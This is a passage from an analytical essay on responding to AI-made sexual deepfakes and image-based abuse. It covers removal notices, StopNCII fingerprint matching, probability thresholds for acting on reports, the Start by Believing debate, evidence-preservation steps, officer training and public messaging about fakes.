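The objection matters to victims too, because someone accused of abuse can send a removal notice. Suppose a woman films a man exposing himself to her on a train and posts the clip to find other witnesses. The clip shows his genitals, and he did not consent to its publication. The Act's criminal offences exclude matters of public concern, but its removal procedure does not include that exception. He could therefore ask the platform to remove a genuine recording of his own offence without claiming it was a deepfake.

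A right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false notices would both reduce this risk. Platforms could also keep a sealed copy of whatever they remove, which the police could request with a warrant. The Act does not require this, so a woman who gets an image removed may lose evidence of who posted it. She should save the web address, username and date before she sends the notice.

### Acting without showing anyone the picture

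Some victims, like Stella in the Australian interviews, dread discussing an image with a stranger. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline runs StopNCII, a free service that lets adult victims act against an image without having that conversation.

The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, which calculates a digital fingerprint of it. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. StopNCII passes it to participating companies, which compare it with the fingerprints of pictures on their sites. If one matches, the company can check the picture against its rules and remove or block it.

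StopNCII's fingerprint for photographs is a hash that records the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits, so shrinking or compressing a picture changes only a few of them. Companies usually treat two pictures as the same if no more than about 31 bits differ. The hash in a provenance record, by contrast, changes completely if anything in the file changes. Nobody can normally rebuild a usable picture from StopNCII's fingerprint.

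The fingerprint also doesn't show whether the image is real, so a victim does not have to bring that up. In its letter, the FTC encourages platforms to share fingerprints of images they have removed with StopNCII, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the person shown is under 18. In Britain, ministers will have to designate a registry, according to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, which gives the Revenge Porn Helpline as an example.

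StopNCII needs a copy of the image to make a fingerprint, so Leila can use it because parents can send her the fake, but Nadia can't because she has no copy. The service also can't reach sites that don't take part. A new AI image made from the same holiday photograph would have a different fingerprint, so matching works best against one picture that keeps spreading.

Platforms could do more before anyone makes an image, such as removing advertisements for sexual deepfake apps, which would place no burden on victims. A letter to Meta's chief executive from Senator Wyden's office (2026) cites the research group AI Forensics, which found 444 connected apps associated with more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January. Some showed their sexual deepfake features only to users who arrived through one of the advertisements, which could fool app store reviewers.

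### How sure to be before acting

An officer or head teacher handling a complaint makes several decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. People who want officials to believe complainants and people who want them to presume innocence often argue as if there were a single decision to make.

Let *F* be the harm of acting on a false report and *T* the harm of failing to act on a true one. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, acting causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing causes *p* × *T*. Acting is the less harmful choice when

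*p* > *F* / (*F* + *T*)

The ratios in the table are illustrative, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

| Decision | Harm of wrongly acting : harm of wrongly not acting | Act if the report is more likely to be true than |
|---|---|---|
| Offer support | Close to 0 : 1 | About 0% |
| Preserve evidence | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Remove a sexual image | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Temporarily separate the two people | 1 : 3 | 25% |
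| Impose ordinary school discipline | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Convict of a crime | 10 : 1 | 91% |

The last ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts don't define proof beyond reasonable doubt as a percentage, and many people would want more than 91 percent certainty. Expulsion from school does more damage than a detention, so it should also require more than 50 percent certainty.

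Suppose an officer thinks Nadia's report is 30 percent likely to be true. On these figures he should help her, preserve evidence and perhaps tell her former boyfriend to stay away from her for now, but nobody should punish the boyfriend. The officer can take these steps without declaring that she is truthful or that the boyfriend is guilty. The presumption of innocence protects the boyfriend from punishment without proof, but it is not a reason for the police to let the group chat be lost.

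Low thresholds also limit the damage that prejudice does. Suppose the evidence would leave a fair officer 50 percent sure, but a prejudiced officer is only 20 percent sure because he distrusts young women. He should still ask the platform to save its data, which may correct his mistake. If he waited until he was 50 percent sure, he wouldn't ask for anything, and his prejudice would decide the case.

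An accused person can fairly reply that temporary measures punish him in practice. Six months' suspension without pay does a foreman great harm. The owner could instead move him to another shift on full pay, away from the apprentices, and set a date to review the decision. The harm to an innocent foreman grows with time, so the owner should be surer of the accusation to continue the arrangement than to start it. If the ratio of that harm to the harm of leaving a guilty foreman in place rises from 1 : 3 to 1 : 1, the certainty he needs rises from 25 to 50 percent.

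Moving Tomas instead would be easier for the firm, but it would penalize him for reporting. In Louisiana, putting the boy on a different bus for a few days would have done him very little harm even if the girls had been wrong.

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that even for a suspension of ten days or less, a public school must tell the pupil what he is accused of, explain the evidence if he denies it and let him give his side. A short conversation can meet these requirements, so they need not delay a search for a picture that may soon disappear.

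### Start by Believing

End Violence Against Women International, an American organisation that trains police and others, launched the Start by Believing campaign in 2011. It asks people to respond with belief and an offer of help when someone tells them about a sexual assault, and many police forces have joined. Supporters want to counter the initial assumption that a complainant is lying, which was common among the detectives in Tuerkheimer's sources.

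In 2016 an Arizona governor's commission on violence against women advised the state's criminal justice agencies not to adopt the slogan. It worried that investigators who promised to believe would look mainly for evidence that confirmed the report, or would appear to, and that defence lawyers would use the promise against them in court. The campaign's supporters answer that an investigation only starts with belief and that officers must still follow the evidence.

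The slogan is better advice for a friend than for a detective. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that victims who tell anyone may tell only people close to them, or strangers online, anonymously. A friend who believes a false story usually does little harm, but one who doubts a true story may discourage the victim from telling anyone else. A detective's conclusions, however, can send someone to prison. Tuerkheimer herself criticised the police in the McLeod case for forming a view too soon, and an officer could make the same mistake in the complainant's favour.

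Police also can't start by believing everyone who reports a crime, because two people may report each other. If Tomas reports a beating and the foreman reports that Tomas forged a video of him, the police can take both reports seriously, secure the phone and ask each of them what happened before deciding anything. An officer could tell Tomas, "Thank you for coming in. I'm going to start by making sure we don't lose anything." Tomas would learn that the officer was acting on his report, and a defence lawyer couldn't quote the officer to suggest that the police had prejudged the case.

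### When the image is missing

Nadia's report is the hardest to handle, but it is not unusual. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes that current and former partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse, and cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6 percent had experienced some form of it. Schools should expect such reports too. In a 2024 survey cited in the letter from Senator Wyden's office, 15 percent of American public high school students knew of AI-made intimate images of somebody at their school.

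A sound procedure would treat the picture as something for investigators to look for, not as the price of their help:

1. **Write down the report at once.** The officer records what Nadia heard, from whom, which app and group it concerned, who belongs to the group and when the messages will vanish.
2. **Preserve what exists the same day.** The officer asks Nadia's friend not to delete anything, to save the group's name and list of members, and to hand over the picture if it is still visible. If the person shown is under 18, the officer should deal with the phone directly, because copying such a picture may itself be a crime. No teacher should ask pupils to collect or forward one.
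3. **Ask the platform to keep its data.** Under the US Stored Communications Act, the police can require a company to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90, without a court order. They need a warrant to read the messages. If the picture has already gone, the company may still have records of who sent something to whom and when.
4. **Question the people who saw it, separately.** The officer asks each of them open questions, such as what was in the background, before telling them what anyone else remembers. If possible, this happens before the former boyfriend learns of the report and can ask his friends to keep quiet.
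5. **Hear the accused and look for traces of how he made it.** These might include the source photograph, an account with a "nudify" app or a payment to one.
6. **Record the result accurately.** If the search finds nothing, the file should say that the police could not establish what happened, not that the report was false.

Witness accounts can largely make up for a missing picture. Suppose an officer is 30 percent sure at first that the picture existed, and Nadia's friend's account is four times as likely if it did as if it didn't. He should then be about 63 percent sure. If a second member of the group, questioned separately, describes the same pose and the same striped sofa, and that match is ten times as likely if the picture existed, he should be about 94 percent sure. The two accounts are weaker evidence if the witnesses have already talked to each other, so the order of the steps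 matters.

Nadia should get help while this goes on. Even if no officer has seen the picture, someone can tell her about counselling, talk through her safety and explain how to report the picture if it turns up.

### Training

Lazard and colleagues recommend clear, consistent training for the police, courts, schools and youth organisations on how sexual deepfakes affect victims and how best to respond. The Swansea researchers, writing for the Academy of Social Sciences, also want police and lawyers to be trained. No published evaluation seems to have tested whether such training changes how officers or teachers handle a report of an AI-made image.

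*Police Training in Sexual Assault Response* (2001), by Kimberly Lonsway and colleagues, found that an American programme improved how recruits conducted simulated interviews with complainants but did little to change their beliefs about rape. A course on synthetic media might therefore do better to drill officers in the six steps above than to try to change their opinions. Teaching them to spot fakes by eye could backfire, as feedback did in the Swansea study.

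A small trial could test whether training helps. Researchers could have an actor report a picture they cannot show to trained and untrained staff, and count how many staff ask to see it before offering help. If training cut that share from 60 to 40 percent, a trial with about 95 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also include some reports that a careful listener would doubt, to check that the training does not teach staff to accept everything.

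### Telling the public about fakes

Most people need to know that an app can make a fake nude of a classmate from one photograph. But in Clark and Lewandowsky's small experiment, simply reminding people that deepfakes exist also made a genuine confession less convincing, so a campaign whose only message is "don't trust what you see" could help Leila but harm Tomas.

Messages could instead specify the kind of picture and what to do with it. A school might tell pupils, "Anyone can make a fake nude from an ordinary photo. If you're sent one, don't pass it on, and tell an adult who sent it." This supports Leila without mentioning videos of beatings. It also asks pupils to tell an adult, which would help Nadia, whose best evidence is a friend who speaks up.

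Advice about recordings of events should focus on how to check them. The Swansea researchers recommend teaching people to evaluate footage by its source, history, digital features and content. A campaign could also tell people to ask for a specific reason when somebody says "it could be AI".

Campaigners should test their messages on genuine recordings as well as fakes. Suppose people reject 50 percent of fakes and 10 percent of genuine clips without any message. A poster that raises these figures to 70 and 30 percent makes people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart, and viewers disbelieve three times as many truthful people. A poster that raises them to 65 and 12 percent is much better, although viewers reject slightly fewer fakes, but an organiser who tested only on fakes would choose the first poster.
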